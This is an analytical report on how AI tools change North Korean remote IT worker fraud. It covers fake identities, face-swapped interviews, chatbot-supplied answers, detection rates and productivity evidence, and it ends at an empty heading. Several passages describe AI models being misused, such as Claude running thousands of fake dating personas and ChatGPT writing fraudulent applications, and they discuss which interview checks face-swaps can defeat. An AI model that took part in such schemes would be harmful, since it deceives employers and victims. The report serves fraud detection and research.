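
### One cell's earnings before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on earnings per worker comes from private files that the code-hosting company GitLab found on its own service and described in February 2026. The files belonged to the manager of a cell that does freelance software development, very probably from Beijing. He kept more than 120 spreadsheets, presentations and other documents that compared each member's income with a target.

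The cell earned $1.64 million between the first quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, against a target of $1.88 million. GitLab calculates that this averaged about $14,000 per member per quarter, excluding the manager. Earnings were highest in the first half of 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lowest in the third quarter of 2025, when members averaged just over $11,000, about a fifth below the average for the whole period.

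This cell's total income fell over those years, which is evidence that chatbots didn't greatly increase what each worker could earn. But earnings per worker may have fallen less than the total, because the cell had two subteams in 2022 and may have had more members then. GitLab doesn't publish the number of members in each quarter. The manager also stopped tracking a consistently high earner in the third quarter of 2025, apparently because the man was returning to North Korea.

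The workers might have earned even less without AI. GitLab suggests that growing public awareness of the scheme may explain the decline in earnings, and lower freelance rates could have had the same effect. GitLab doesn't report whether or when the cell's members adopted chatbots. AI could also have saved them many hours without raising their income, because earnings don't measure how long the work took.

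These files could support a much better estimate because they cover the same people from before ChatGPT's release until almost three years after it. If GitLab published each member's quarterly income without names, researchers could at least remove the effect of people joining and leaving.

### Automating identities and interviews

The same GitLab report describes another team that had created at least 135 false identities by September 2024. (Some later reports credit this finding to GitHub, a rival company.) The team built software that automated most of its work, including generating faces, forging passports, opening accounts and contacting possible clients. It had a database of more than 73,000 sales leads and got access to at least 48 private codebases. GitLab publishes no earnings for this team, so nobody outside the team can tell whether the effort was profitable.

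Only part of this automation was AI. The team used face-swapping software and AI-generated photographs, but much of the rest was ordinary scripting and photo editing, which existed long before ChatGPT. The team also started work in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. AI's share of the labour saved could therefore be small compared with that of older tools, unless chatbots also helped the team write the software.

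The number of identities per person may not have risen much either. GitLab found a lone operator, active from at least May 2021 to February 2025, who controlled 21 personas and edited his own picture into stolen documents. The automated team had 13.5 false identities for each of the ten GitLab accounts or developer identities it used. The number per person could be higher, because ten accounts may represent fewer than ten people and the team probably created more identities after September 2024. Still, the lone operator shows that one person could manage many identities without an automated system.

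Identities made in bulk are also useful only if they pass checks. The team passed just over 40% of the identity verifications it attempted. Another worker, probably in Moscow, instead put more effort into a few detailed personas. In 2025 he got a job at a small American technology agency and then contracts with five other organisations. He and a colleague discussed paying laptop hosts a fixed fee plus their electricity and internet bills.

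*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an operation that used both AI and hired help. In June 2025, a supposed AI architect from Florida applied for a job at Nisos. During the interviews, the candidate's eyes moved across the screen as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. The interviewers then asked about a hurricane they had made up, and the candidate reported a little rain and wind.

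Nisos sent the candidate a specially prepared laptop. Its camera showed the investigators a closet full of other machines. About 40 devices were on the network, about 20 of them in active use, and the cell had several personas employed at different companies. Willing Americans hosted the equipment.

The evidence of AI in this interview is indirect, since a candidate who reads from a screen could be reading a colleague's messages. If Nisos is right, the tool may have replaced a coach or a more fluent colleague, but somebody still had to sit in front of the camera. The tool also did not reduce the cost of hosting, which was probably already low. If each active device served one job paying $8,000 a month, and the host received $100 for each device, hosting would have cost about 1.25% of the pay.

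### Paying people for work that AI might do

In October 2026 the FBI reported that teams are increasingly getting jobs at Western companies and then hiring freelancers to do the work for a fraction of the salary. Most of these freelancers are in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries. The teams also pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to attend interviews and to apply by hand to as many vacancies as they can in a set period.

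Americans do other work, such as hosting laptops, shipping packages and submitting fingerprints. Some rent out social media or professional networking accounts that have years of genuine activity. The FBI says the purpose of all this hiring is to evade improved detection, withstand police action and hold more jobs at once.

The hired applicants and programmers reveal the most about how far AI can replace paid labour, because language models can write both applications and code. If a chatbot could do a whole job with little supervision, a team could keep the money it now pays the freelancer. A team that still pays people for this work therefore probably doesn't find AI a full substitute.

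However, freelancers may use AI too. The probable contractors whom OpenAI banned in 2025 were using ChatGPT to fill in applications, and the FBI doesn't say whether the people who apply "manually" write their own text. The freelancers are also cheap. In the cost account, a month of daily work with AI takes 120 hours of a team member's time, worth $1,560. A freelancer who charges less than that saves the team money even if its members could do the job themselves.

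AI could also plausibly cause the extra hiring itself. If each job takes less work, a team can hold more jobs, and each one still needs an identity, a host and perhaps a stand-in. In the cost account, AI cuts the labour for each job by a third, from 1,610 hours to 1,070. A hundred workers who put in 14 hours a day, six days a week, could hold about 181 jobs without AI and 272 with it, so they would need 50% more hosts and stand-ins.

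This explains the hiring of hosts and stand-ins better than the hiring of programmers. In the example, the team's own members do all the daily work and would have to subcontract it only if they won more jobs than they could handle. That could happen if AI helped more with getting jobs than with doing them, moving the bottleneck from the interview to the daily work. But a team with too many jobs would have little reason to pay people to send more applications. The FBI may be describing different teams, some short of jobs and others short of programmers.

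Limits on each account could also create demand for people. Heiner describes a Ukrainian woman who lent her identity to a North Korean worker. Upwork then blocked the account because he had worked for at least 19 hours. When clients pay by the hour, a team can bill only as many hours per account as one person could plausibly work, however fast the work gets done. To use AI to earn more from hourly contracts, the team therefore needs more accounts, and may need more people to lend them.

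Knowing how many hours of hired help each job takes would help separate these explanations. If AI is just letting teams hold more jobs, hours per job should stay roughly constant for hosts and stand-ins while total hours rise. If teams are hiring people mainly to get past better checks, hours per job should rise. The FBI doesn't publish the number of jobs or hours, but it reports that facilitators now do a wider variety of tasks, which suggests that each job needs more human help than before. This fits the FBI's emphasis on detection. It is only weak evidence against a large AI effect, because a team could face tougher checks and still save much labour elsewhere.

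### The dating-app comparison

Other frauds also combine AI with paid staff. In February 2026, OpenAI described a fake dating agency in Cambodia that used an automated chatbot alongside staff who prompted ChatGPT by hand. According to OpenAI, another scam network used ChatGPT for internal announcements and for documents that seemed to concern recruitment, working conditions and staff discipline, so it evidently still had a workforce to manage.

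The Chinese dating-app studio in Anthropic's September 2026 report is the clearest example of how such a fraud divides its labour. Claude ran the fake personas without anyone supervising each conversation. In two weeks it sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. If a person could type 1,000 messages a day, sending that many would have taken about 170 people working every day for those two weeks.

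The studio still needed gig workers for live video, about one for every three AI personas, and used them to persuade users that the app was genuine. It paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. AI also sped up their work, since a smaller model suggested three replies to each message and the worker tapped one.

The three-to-one ratio counts profiles, not hours of work, and nobody knows how many people the studio would have hired without AI. It may have hired more people because AI let it run such a large network. But the case shows that a fraud can automate most of its conversations and still need real people when a victim expects to see one.

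The studio's ratio probably understates how many people an employment fraud needs. On the dating apps, a few real people on video could make the whole feed seem genuine. But an employer wants to see the particular person it hired, so a stand-in who appears as one persona doesn't make the other three more convincing. Each job also needs its own laptop and someone to do the work.

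## Estimating the change in detectability

AI can make a false applicant more convincing, but using it can also leave new evidence for investigators. Estimating the net effect on detectability requires measuring the share of fraudulent workers that employers catch at each stage, how long they take to detect those they hire, and the false alarm rate (the share of honest people wrongly flagged). The false alarm rate matters because an employer can always catch more fraud by treating more people as suspects.

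### The available figures

Amazon comes closest to publishing a catch rate. ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* reports that the company has blocked at least 1,800 applicants and found one worker who got through. That would be a catch rate of over 99.9% if no one else got through, but Amazon can't count workers it hasn't found. Some of the blocked applicants may also have been honest, so the figures don't provide a false-alarm rate either.

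Nobody knows how many of these workers there are, partly because companies don't have to disclose that they hired one. In its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, Verizon estimated the number from the identities the workers use. It counted about 15,000 possible stolen identities and took a typical worker to use three to five, which gives 3,000 to 5,000 workers. If each worker held one job at a time and each job lasted six months, they would fill 6,000 to 10,000 jobs a year. The 320 companies where CrowdStrike found workers in a year would then equal 3 to 5% of those jobs. This percentage is very rough. Verizon calls its estimate considerably uncertain, and CrowdStrike's count leaves out workers caught only by other firms or the FBI.

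*M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by the Google-owned incident-response firm Mandiant, provides the best figure for time to detection. In the North Korean IT worker cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 122 days, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. Several workers went undetected for more than a year. If every worker faced the same risk of discovery each day, a median of 122 days would mean an average of about 176 days, or just under six months.

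That is near the bottom of the five-to-ten-month range for jobs in Chapman's scheme, most of which predated ChatGPT. But the Chapman range includes jobs that ended for any reason, while Mandiant's median covers only workers who were discovered, at companies that called in investigators. These groups are too different for the comparison to show whether AI has helped workers stay longer.

Employers have also become better at detecting intrusions in general. Across all of Mandiant's cases, the share of organisations that detected the intrusion themselves rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. Time to detection could therefore fall even while AI helps workers hide.

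### The signals AI removes, leaves and adds

The July 2026 alert from the FBI and its partner governments lists 15 warning signs, nine for online platforms and six for employers. One is a profile with errors that look like inaccurate machine translation. According to the same entry, North Koreans may use large language models to write convincing profiles and messages, so this sign may be absent.

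AI could plausibly weaken three more of the 15 signs: visible editing of identity documents, refusal to join video meetings, and hints that several people are operating one account, since a chatbot can give them all the same writing style. Another sign, video that looks artificially generated, exists mainly because of AI. Better text and pictures do little to hide the other ten, which mostly concern accounts, connections, working hours and payment. Examples include several accounts that share an identity document or internet address, an account that stays logged in for unusually long periods, and a user who posts false reviews of their own work.

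| Signal | What AI changes | What employers and investigators can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor English | A chatbot can write fluent messages | Unscripted conversation |
| Thin work history | A chatbot can invent a detailed career | Former employers and schools |
| Crude photo edits | Image software makes edits harder to see | The same picture or document on several accounts |
| Mismatched faces | Software can alter a photo or live video | Flaws in the video; pictures from earlier meetings |
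| Remote-control software | Little | Software and hardware connected to the laptop |
| Shared addresses and accounts | Little | Links between applicants, devices and payments |
| Use of a chatbot | Creates a new record | Prompts and payments held by the AI company |

Profile photos have probably weakened most as a signal. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of how accurately people identify fake pictures of faces. In many of them, people without training did little better than chance on high-quality fakes. A recruiter who judges a photo by eye therefore learns almost nothing from it.

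Some checks that seem to have failed because of AI were already weak. *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (Nisos, 2026) points out that a standard background check confirms that an identity is real, but not that it belongs to the applicant. A stolen identity would therefore have passed the same check in 2021. Nisos sells more thorough vetting, but this reasoning doesn't depend on its product.

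Signals that AI does not affect can still change for other reasons. For example, smaller laptop farms have fewer suspicious devices at each address, whether or not the workers use a chatbot.

AI companies' records are a new source of evidence, but employers can't see them. A facilitator who buys AI access for a team may also leave a payment record. According to jcmunera (2026), Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 malicious users of Claude from March 2025 to February 2026, and Anthropic had taken action against all of them. Those users were involved in many kinds of misuse, so the number shows only that AI companies find malicious accounts. Finding an account helps an employer only if the AI company can connect it to a particular job and tells someone.

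### Face-swapping in interviews

The clearest public case comes from Bitso, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. In Bitso's *Interview with the Chollima III*, a recruiter describes a candidate who said he was from Jalisco, Mexico, but that he didn't speak Spanish. He joined the call with his camera off, and when she asked him to turn it on, he looked like a robot and his mouth moved strangely. She recorded him and hung up, and his LinkedIn profile later disappeared. Bitso's security team studied the recording and concluded that the candidate was a North Korean who was altering his cheeks, mouth and chin in real time.

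In another case, a Polish AI company interviewed two candidates with artificial faces. Its interviewers suspected that one person was playing both, partly because he seemed more confident the second time. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, examined the details in 2025 and found that they fit known North Korean tactics. This does not identify the person, since an ordinary fraudster could use the same methods.

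CrowdStrike's evidence has the opposite weakness. The workers it saw paying for face-swapping services were North Korean, but its 2025 report says only that they "very likely" use the technology in live interviews, as Gerut reported. That is an assessment, so it doesn't count as a set of confirmed cases. Microsoft found that workers put their faces into stolen identity documents, but that finding concerns still pictures, not live interviews.

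Together, these sources make it reasonable to believe that some workers swap faces live. They don't show how often workers do it or how often it gets them a job, though Bitso's candidate failed to get one.

Lack of skill probably isn't holding the teams back. Unit 42 asked a researcher with no experience of image manipulation to create a false identity for a live video interview. The researcher succeeded in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. However, the fake only had to be "passable", and the researcher didn't have to fool an interviewer. The picture broke down when the researcher moved quickly, passed a hand over the face or changed the lighting, and the lips lagged slightly behind the speech.

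An estimate of uplift should compare face-changing software with what teams did before, which was to avoid video or hire a stand-in. A stand-in's face has no digital flaws, so a team that switches to software may save money but become easier to catch in the interview. The software could help more after the hire, because the worker can keep the same false face in later meetings. If a stand-in attends only the interview, the worker's face won't match the one the interviewer saw.

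### How well people and software spot fake video

People do better than chance on many fake videos, but they also distrust many real ones. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real videos. They were equally confident about both, so an interviewer's confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy.

Newer fake videos are harder for people to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two collections of manipulated faces, but only 52.6% of the clips that recent video models generated from scratch. They wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real videos in each collection.

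The 52.6% figure is the least relevant to a job interview, because a fraudulent candidate has to respond live and usually alters a real person's face. An interviewer has more than five seconds, hears the candidate and can ask them to move. But the volunteers knew they were looking for fakes, while most interviewers are thinking about whether the candidate can do the job.

Software has similar trouble with videos unlike the ones it was trained on. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on the newest clips, and the best one rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video 69.7% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. When the researchers retrained one detector on clips from a recent model, its score rose above 90% on clips from several other new models, which suggests that much of the failure came from outdated training data.

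There is less research on live video. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) found that none of 13 widely cited collections for testing detectors covers real-time or streaming conditions. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill this gap with a small experiment from October 2026, which recorded six volunteers in 108 live sessions, 36 with their own faces and 72 with swapped ones. On the same scale, the detector scored 0.878 when people sat still and 0.988 when it averaged its results over a series of requested movements. The complete system missed two of the 72 face-swapped sessions and rejected four of the 36 genuine ones.

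This experiment also complicates some standard advice. In July 2025 the FBI suggested asking candidates to wave a hand in front of their face, because this may make an AI-generated video malfunction, and Unit 42 called a similar test the most effective method. Against one of the two face-swapping tools in the experiment, covering part of the face lowered the detector's score from 0.910 to 0.840. Firc and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they had only six volunteers and made several comparisons. The swapped faces also took longer to complete requested actions, typically by about a second, and this delay was most revealing when people had to cover part of their face. An action that lowers the detector's score can therefore still expose a face swap through the delay, but employers can't assume that last year's test still works.

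### What gave known workers away

In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 discovered that a software engineer it had just hired was North Korean. According to KnowBe4's *Incident Report Summary*, he had passed a background check under a stolen American identity and attended four video interviews, where he matched the photo on his application. The photo was a stock picture altered with AI, and if it already resembled him, he wouldn't have needed to alter his face during the interviews.

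ITPro's *Cyber firm KnowBe4 unknowingly hired a North Korean hacker* reports that the hacker began loading malware as soon as he received his work computer. Security software raised an alarm on 15 July. He told the security team that he was following a router guide to fix a speed problem, and the team then tried to get him on a call. KnowBe4 shared its evidence with Mandiant and the FBI, and reported that it had lost no data.

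A delay in a new IT worker's commands revealed to Amazon that he was far away. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that commands from his laptop took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's systems in Seattle, when those from a worker in the United States should have taken only tens of milliseconds. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said the company wouldn't have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*.

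In both cases, the worker passed the hiring process and was detected through his laptop. Fluent text and an altered photo don't hide malware or shorten the distance between the laptop and the person typing. At Bitso, by contrast, the altered face alerted the recruiter. These cases suggest that AI helps workers more before they are hired than afterwards, but three cases can't establish a pattern, and companies choose which detections to publicise.

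AI could still help fraudulent workers keep their jobs longer by improving their work. Poor performance used to end some placements within a few pay cheques, but experts told Verizon that some employers were surprised to learn that their best new recruits were using false identities. Verizon doesn't say how many of those recruits used AI. If chatbots have helped more weak workers do acceptable work, managers have lost one of the few warning signs they could spot without security software.

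### Why most flagged applicants are honest

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 job applicants are fraudulent. A check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest applicants. AI then makes the fraudulent applicants more convincing, and the catch rate falls to 60%.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applicants flagged | 18 | 12 |
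| Fraudulent applicants who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Share of flagged applicants who are fraudulent | 8% | 6% |

Four times as many frauds pass the check, but the employer would hardly notice, because its list of flagged applicants shrinks only from 218 names to 212, and the great majority are honest in both cases. If the employer investigated everyone on the list, it would find a third fewer frauds than before and might conclude that the scheme was declining.

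At this base rate, the detection methods tested in experiments on fake video would flag far more honest applicants than frauds. If interviewers caught 72% of the frauds and wrongly suspected 21% of honest applicants, as the participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* did, they would flag about 14 frauds and 2,100 honest people. Fewer than 1% of the people they suspected would be fraudulent. If all 20 frauds swapped their faces, the system that Firc and colleagues tested would catch 19 of them but also reject about 1,100 honest applicants. A check like that is more useful for a few finalists the employer already has doubts about.

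### Combining weak signals

In October 2026 the FBI advised companies that no single sign can reliably identify a North Korean worker. It recommends "identity in depth", which means checking identity repeatedly during employment and investigating when several weak signals occur together. Recruiters, managers, security staff and IT staff each see different signals, so they need to share them. For instance, a recruiter may know that an applicant changed their delivery address, while only IT staff can see remote-control software on the laptop.

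Another invented example shows why combining signals helps. Suppose again that 20 of 10,000 applicants are fraudulent. Each of five signals appears in 60% of the fraudulent applicants and 10% of the honest ones, and the signals occur independently.

| Rule for flagging an applicant | Frauds flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged who are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular signal | 12 | 998 | 1% |
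| At least three of the five signals | 14 | 85 | 14% |
| AI removes one signal; at least three of the other four | 10 | 37 | 20% |
| AI removes one signal; at least two of the other four | 16 | 522 | 3% |

Requiring three signals catches slightly more frauds than relying on one and cuts false alarms by more than 90%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because honest people often show several signals at once too. Someone who has just moved may have a new address, phone number and bank account.

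The FBI warns that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks" of false alarms that could harm legitimate employees and exclude qualified applicants. It advises against relying only on lists of banned names, which are unreliable and can hurt the people whose identities the workers stole. Instead, it suggests requiring several identity documents or a live check, reviewing each case properly, and adjusting the system as results come in.

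AI makes this balance harder to keep. If a chatbot removes one of the five signals and the employer still requires three, the employer catches 10 frauds instead of 14. If the employer then requires only two, it catches 16, and detection would seem to have improved if judged by catch rate alone. But the employer would also suspect six times as many honest applicants as before.

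## Using experiments on honest workers to estimate single stages

None of the field evidence compares the same workers with and without AI. Researchers have made that comparison among honest jobseekers, freelancers and programmers, so an investigator can use their results for any stage of the fraud that resembles ordinary job-hunting or work. Employers review a false applicant's cover letter alongside everyone else's, and a software bug takes the same work to fix whoever fixes it. The method doesn't work for device hosting or stolen identities, which have no honest equivalent.

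A borrowed figure is most reliable when the people in the experiment had similar skills to the team's, did a similar task and had similar alternatives to AI. The experiment should measure an outcome the team profits from, such as job offers, not just better-written letters. About as many rival applicants should be using AI as in the team's case, and the AI model should be about as capable as the team's. If one of these conditions fails but the direction of the error is clear, the figure can still serve as an upper or lower limit.

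Unlike most people in these experiments, North Korean teams have managers, templates and fluent colleagues to help them, so AI should add less than it does for someone working alone. But they also work in a second language, which leaves more for AI to improve.

### Help with résumés

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023; later papers cite van Inwegen as Wiles) reports the largest experiment, on 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in the summer of 2021. A random half got a tool that underlined errors in their profiles, which served as their résumés, and suggested corrections. Among the 194,700 with usable profiles, employers hired within a month 3.1% of those without the tool and 3.3% of those with it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3 to 13%).

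The tool didn't change how many applications people sent or how many interviews they got, so in the model of jobs held, the gain would appear in the offer rate. An investigator who counted only first interviews, as Okta did, would miss it.

The sample is relevant to a team working in English as a second language, because over 80% of the jobseekers were in countries where English isn't the native language. Their hiring rate rose from 2.6% to 2.9%, about the same relative gain as for everyone else.

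The baseline is a bigger problem, because grammar checkers existed before ChatGPT and a team without modern AI would still have one. A chatbot's uplift is only what it adds beyond that. The checker in the experiment improved spelling mainly among the weaker half of writers, so a team whose manager already corrected its drafts would have gained less than 8% from it. A chatbot might add more than the checker did, since it can rewrite a résumé for every vacancy.

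Even the full 8% would be a modest gain. A team that needed 2,200 applications per offer, like the Nisos cell, would need about 2,040.

### When every applicant has the same help

Van Inwegen and colleagues couldn't measure whether the extra people hired took jobs that other jobseekers would have gotten. If they did, giving everyone the tool would produce a smaller gain, or none.

Language models caused this problem on a large scale at Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short contracts. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied its coding jobs. Before language models, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job, so employers had good reason to value tailoring.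 Once language models were common, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million cover letters from the same site, which launched its own AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. Only some membership plans included the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. They estimated that access made employers 5.2% more likely to contact a worker, but this estimate isn't robust. Workers with access used the tool for less than a fifth of their bids, so any effect of each AI-written letter could be several times larger.

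The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it.

An invented example separates the effect of competition from that of employers losing interest. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, the employer interviews ten, and a tailored letter doubles an applicant's weight in the selection. The team needs AI to tailor its letter.

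| Situation | Team's chance of an interview with AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team tailors its letter | 20% | 10% | 2 times |
| Everyone else tailors too | 10% | 5% | 2 times |
| Everyone else tailors, and employers ignore letters | 10% | 10% | None |

When every applicant uses AI to tailor cover letters, the team does no better than it did before AI, but it would do worse if it alone stopped using AI. A before-and-after comparison would miss this uplift from AI. The uplift disappears only when employers stop considering the letters, which is roughly what happened on Freelancer.com.

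Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. If Anthropic is right that many North Korean workers can barely code, the spread of AI may have helped them a little by making their proposals harder to tell apart from those of better applicants. If they are highly skilled, as the FBI says many are, it may have hurt them. Neither percentage measures how much AI helps a single team, because the simulation changes every applicant's proposal at once.

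Employers on Freelancer.com responded by paying more attention to workers' records on the site. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%. This could have made established accounts more valuable to North Korean teams and given them a reason to rent such accounts besides avoiding detection.

AI still saves time on each letter, but honest applicants save time too. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn figure that applications rose by 45% in a year. If the number of vacancies stayed the same, each application's chance of success would fall by about 31%, and a team would have to send 45% more to get as many interviews as before. Freelancer.com limits bids to six a month on a free account and 100 on an $8.95 plan, so a team that writes faster on a site like that soon needs more accounts.

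The 5.2% could be too low for a supervised team. Most people submitted the tool's drafts almost unchanged, but those who spent longer editing got more offers, so a team whose manager revises its drafts might do better than the typical user. However, people may also have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best. The figure is probably too high for a team that already wrote good letters, because access to the tool improved tailoring most among workers who had previously done little of it.

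### Help in interviews

The evidence on interviews is much weaker. The closest thing to a test of AI help is an older experiment by interviewing.io, a site for practice interviews. Participants in 37 mock coding interviews had instructions to rely on ChatGPT. The technology blog stdlib reports how many passed:

| Type of question | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Standard problems from a public practice site | 73% |
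| Slightly modified versions | 67% |
| Original problems | 25% |
| The site's usual pass rate | 53% |

The interviewers didn't detect any cheating, according to IT Services Circle's *How Hard Is It to Cheat with ChatGPT in Technical Interviews?*

If the three groups were about equal, each had only a dozen interviews, so one more pass would have raised a group's rate by about eight percentage points. The 53% doesn't come from a proper control group either, but from the site's ordinary users. The low rate on original problems may also be out of date, since current models are far better at unfamiliar programming problems. But the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions is still relevant. The supposed AI architect whom Nisos interviewed gave himself away when asked about a hurricane the interviewers had made up.

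More recent data show how common AI help has become. Fabric's *AI in Recruitment* analysed 19,368 interviews that its software conducted between July 2025 and January 2026. The software flagged 38.5% of all candidates for cheating, and 48% of those interviewing for technical roles. Of the flagged candidates, 61% scored above the pass mark, but some of them would have passed anyway, so this figure doesn't measure uplift. Fabric also sells cheating detection. According to SocialTalent's *Fabric's Cheating Data Argues Against the Interview It Sells*, a flag means only that the estimated probability of cheating crossed a threshold.

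Built In reports that in a 2025 survey by the professional network Blind, 20% of American workers said they had secretly used AI in job interviews. A North Korean team that uses AI in interviews is therefore competing with many honest workers who do the same. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) describes a survey of 32 professionals who recruit software engineers. Most worked for organisations that hadn't changed their methods to deal with AI coding tools. The recruiters found it harder to assess candidates' skills, though according to the paper this doesn't make remote interviews useless.

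AI can also help candidates practise. *Designing Conversational AI to Support Think-Aloud Practice in Technical Interview Preparation* (2025) tested a practice tool for coding interviews, but it measured what users thought of the tool, not whether they got jobs.

The mock-interview result on standard questions probably overstates how much AI helps a North Korean team, because a fluent colleague or a stand-in could take the interview without AI. The result on original questions probably understates it, because the experiment used a weaker model. AI could help most when a team has no fluent English speaker to send.

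### Help with programming

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the best-known trial of AI in daily programming, run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed AI for some tasks and forbade it for others.

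*IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, reports that developers in a METR study expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39%). The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much, but the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust workers' own estimates.

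METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

Selection was a more serious problem for the second trial than sample size. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected to suit AI, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

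Surveys give much higher figures. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent to its survey claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they had the earlier trial in mind.

The trials probably understate how much a North Korean worker gains from AI. Developers who have known a project for years have less to ask a chatbot than someone who has just joined a company under a false name. A fraudulent worker may also care less about code quality. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers showing that individual productivity gains have lasted, while review time, bugs and incidents have grown several times faster. A fraudulent worker can keep the time saved while honest colleagues deal with the bugs, at least until the employer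 dismisses him.

### AI agents that complete whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can do a paid project alone, whereas the developer trials measure people working with AI. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task. The index contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

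In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Some of the early improvement came from a better setup for the agents. The Center for AI Safety gave each one up to 24 hours per project, professional software and a separate AI critic that checked the work. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At the $13 an hour used in the earlier cost account, a North Korean worker's time for the median project would also cost about $150, so an agent that used its whole budget would free up the worker's time for other jobs without making the project much cheaper.

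The index could overstate or understate how much AI helps the fraud. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, work with clients and teamwork, which are a large part of a salaried developer's job. But they included animation, architecture and other visual work that a developer rarely does and that agents often get wrong. The agents also worked alone, whereas a trained programmer could fix a project that was nearly right. And keeping a job may not require professional-quality work.

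Tests on one employer's real work suggest that agents still can't replace a whole employee. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) then tested newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

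### How many jobs one worker could hold

These results can give a rough range for the number of jobs one person could do at once. Suppose someone works 84 hours a week, or 364 a month, and each job takes 160 hours a month without AI. The last column assumes that 40 of each job's 160 hours go to meetings and live conversations, which AI can't shorten.

| Effect of AI on the work | Jobs per worker if AI can speed up everything | Jobs per worker with 40 live hours per job |
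|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4% less time (METR's new developers) | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 18% less time (METR's returning developers) | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| AI does 41.3% of the work alone | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Three times as fast (METR's survey) | 6.8 | 4.6 |

The figure without AI is within the range of one to three jobs per identity in the Georgia case. The 41.3% row is optimistic because it assumes that agents would do as well on salaried work as on freelance projects and that the worker spends no time checking the results for failures.

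As programming gets faster, meetings and conversations make up a larger share of the time each job takes. For a worker who programs three times as fast, they make up half. Meetings at two companies can also clash, so the team may need a stand-in for one of them even if the worker has plenty of hours left.

The METR trials may not capture the benefit of doing other work while an agent runs, which matters especially to someone with several jobs. METR (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it difficult to time any single task. A fraudulent worker could attend one employer's meeting while an agent works for another, so the time the agent takes would hardly reduce the number of jobs he could hold.

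### Combining the estimates

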